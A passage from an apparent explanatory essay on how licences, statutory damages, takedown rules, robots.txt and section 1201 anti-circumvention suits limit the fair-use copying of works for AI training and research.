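Other courts have been more willing to override such terms. The lyrics website Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it arranged straight and curly apostrophes to spell "red-handed" in Morse code. The pattern turned up in Google's results. Genius didn't own the lyrics and sued for breach of its terms, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the claim, because Genius was only trying to prevent copying. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed contract claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped public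 posts. X's users own those posts, and he thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system.

These rulings do little for a university library, because it signs licences and depends on the publisher for continued access. A publisher that suspects a breach can cut off the whole campus while the two sides argue. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Unfair licensing practices*, libraries told researchers that publishers have pushed since 2023 to ban the use of e-books and e-journals with AI systems. Virtually every digital copy that researchers want to use comes with a restrictive licence, according to Authors Alliance's *Contractual Override* (2025).

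Legislatures can stop contracts from overriding copyright exceptions by making such terms void, as the EU and Singapore did for some kinds of text and data mining. Band's *Protecting Library Exceptions Against Contract Override* describes laws in more than thirty countries that protect library exceptions this way. US law has no such general rule, so an American researcher with a good fair use argument may have less freedom than a European one with a narrower exception.

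### The price of being wrong

A US court can award statutory damages without proof of loss if the owner registered the work in time. At the rates Anthropic faced in *Bartz*, damages for 1,000 works would ordinarily range from $750,000 to $30 million, and could reach $150 million if the infringement was wilful.

Suppose a start-up copies 1,000 registered books to train a research tool, and its lawyers think it has a 90 per cent chance of winning on fair use. Its defence would cost $2 million, and losing would add $10 million in damages. The expected cost of relying on fair use is $3 million, so the start-up would do better to buy a $1 million licence, even though it probably doesn't need one. Gibson warned that a judge may later treat such payments as proof of a licensing market. ROSS shows how much the cost of a defence matters, because it closed five years before the appeals court decided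 whether its copying was fair.

Congress made one concession to non-profit institutions by requiring courts to waive statutory damages when a library or school employee copied a work while reasonably believing the use was fair. This removes the largest risk, but the institution can still face legal fees.

Most people never get as far as a lawsuit. Under a 1998 law, a website keeps its protection from liability for users' uploads if it promptly removes material after the copyright owner complains. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy", and Universal had YouTube take it down. YouTube restored it some weeks later, and Lenz sued Universal.

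In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a complaint. But the owner only has to honestly believe the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable. The case, which concerned less than half a minute of video, settled in 2018, eleven years after the dispute began. Companies now send enormous numbers of complaints using software that can recognise a song but can't reliably tell a parody from a pirated copy. YouTube also has its own matching system, which lets owners block or profit from a video without sending a legal complaint.

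Orphan works raise a different problem, because nobody can find the owner to ask for permission. Cornell University's library told the Copyright Office that it had spent more than $50,000 seeking permission to digitise 343 old agricultural books, or about $146 a book, and couldn't identify an owner for 58 per cent of them. Under Gordon's theory, the fair use argument is strong here because no deal is possible. But an owner may appear after the copying, so a cautious library won't digitise the book. In 2008 the Senate passed a bill to limit the damages owed by people who had searched diligently for the owner, but the House never voted on it.

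### Is robots.txt a lock?

Developers who collect web pages face a much weaker barrier, the requests in a site's robots.txt file. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring them. Judge Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025), he compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, also refused to let Ziff Davis try again with more evidence of how the industry treats these files.

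The comparison is right because a program can read the page without doing anything to the file. In Europe, the same file can have legal force as an opt-out from commercial mining. In the United States, obeying it is mostly voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research that found crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta following the instructions as written.

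The share of sites that restrict AI crawlers depends on which sites researchers count. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that the share opting out of training ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic. Earlier studies that Lawenda cites found much higher rates among popular sites. By the end of 2023, 48 per cent of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. In another study, 60 per cent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 per cent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys every request therefore loses a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

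The requests also don't always show what an owner wants. In the Czech Republic, 78 per cent of opt-outs came from a platform's or host's default settings. Opt-outs can affect more than AI companies, too. Among Polish sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, 53 per cent also blocked Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many researchers use. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts the same warning from an audit of 14,000 websites, that opt-outs can hinder archiving and research because robots.txt can't distinguish them from commercial training.

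### Suits against scrapers

Website owners who want something stronger than a request use tests that distinguish people from programs, or encryption that conceals a video's underlying file. Several recent suits concern whether getting past these barriers violates section 1201.

| Suit | Barrier | Early ruling on circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | robots.txt | Dismissed |
| Record companies v. Udio | YouTube's encryption | Can proceed |
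| Google v. SerpApi | Google's SearchGuard | Dismissed, with leave to amend part |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | Google's SearchGuard | Mostly can proceed |
| YouTube creators v. ByteDance | YouTube's protections | Can proceed |

None of these rulings decides whether anyone broke the law, because the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. Other YouTube creators can pursue similar scraping suits against Snap, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), and against Apple, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

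The Udio case depends on whether YouTube's encryption controls access to videos or only prevents copying. Udio says it only prevents copying, because anyone can watch a YouTube video. If that is right, Udio could lawfully get around the encryption and then argue that copying the songs for training was fair use. The judge compared the encryption to that on DVDs, which courts treat as an access control, but let Udio raise the argument again once there is evidence of how YouTube's encryption works.

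SerpApi sells data scraped from Google's search results, and its customers include the AI search company Perplexity. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to try to block such scraping. On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi. She held that section 1201 doesn't cover results with no copyrighted material, and that for the rest Google had to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, according to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed*.

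Reddit did better later that month because it described its agreement with Google in detail. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the argument that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person may read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else.

This reasoning could remove whole areas from fair use. Arriba Soft won its case over thumbnails after its program collected pictures from the open web. If the photographer's site had used something like SearchGuard, Arriba might have lost under section 1201 without a court asking whether its search engine was useful. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that Google built its business by scraping the web, and that barriers aimed at AI companies shut out everyone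 else too.

Reddit has also sued Anthropic in California for breach of its user agreement, without claiming copyright infringement. The decisions on Genius and X suggest that a court could override part of that claim, because Reddit's users own most of what they post.

### Who can still copy?

Large developers can get around most of these obstacles. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for access. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, which have no encryption and usually no licence terms, and it could afford a $1.5 billion settlement over its use of pirated copies. A small developer can't buy books on that scale or risk a large award of damages. Section 1201 adds to the risk, because a court can award up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi put its theoretical exposure in the Google case at $7 trillion, according to the certification company AI CERTs. No court would award that much,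 but a tiny fraction of it would ruin most companies.

University researchers are better placed than start-ups if an exemption covers their work and their library's licences don't forbid it. The University of California's library committee, UCOLASC (2026), has taken up fair use, text and data mining, and AI rights in the university's negotiations with publishers. A small college has much less bargaining power, and an independent scholar has none.

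Owners reply that only locks and terms protect them before the damage is done. A lawsuit takes years, and a scraper may hide behind thousands of borrowed internet addresses. Reddit (2025) alleges in its complaint that Perplexity's citations of its pages increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. Reddit also lets users delete posts about matters such as illness or addiction, but deleting a post does not remove a copy that another company has kept.

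This is a strong argument for paywalls and for limits on mass scraping, especially since robots.txt has so little legal force in the United States, but it doesn't justify stopping a historian from analysing a film she has bought. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes an EU-wide research exception that neither contracts nor digital locks could override, and that would also cover partnerships with companies. Owners have reason to worry about these partnerships, as Stability AI's use of LAION's dataset shows. The American mining exemption addresses that risk by requiring lawful copies and secure storage, but publishers can still forbid the same research in their licences.
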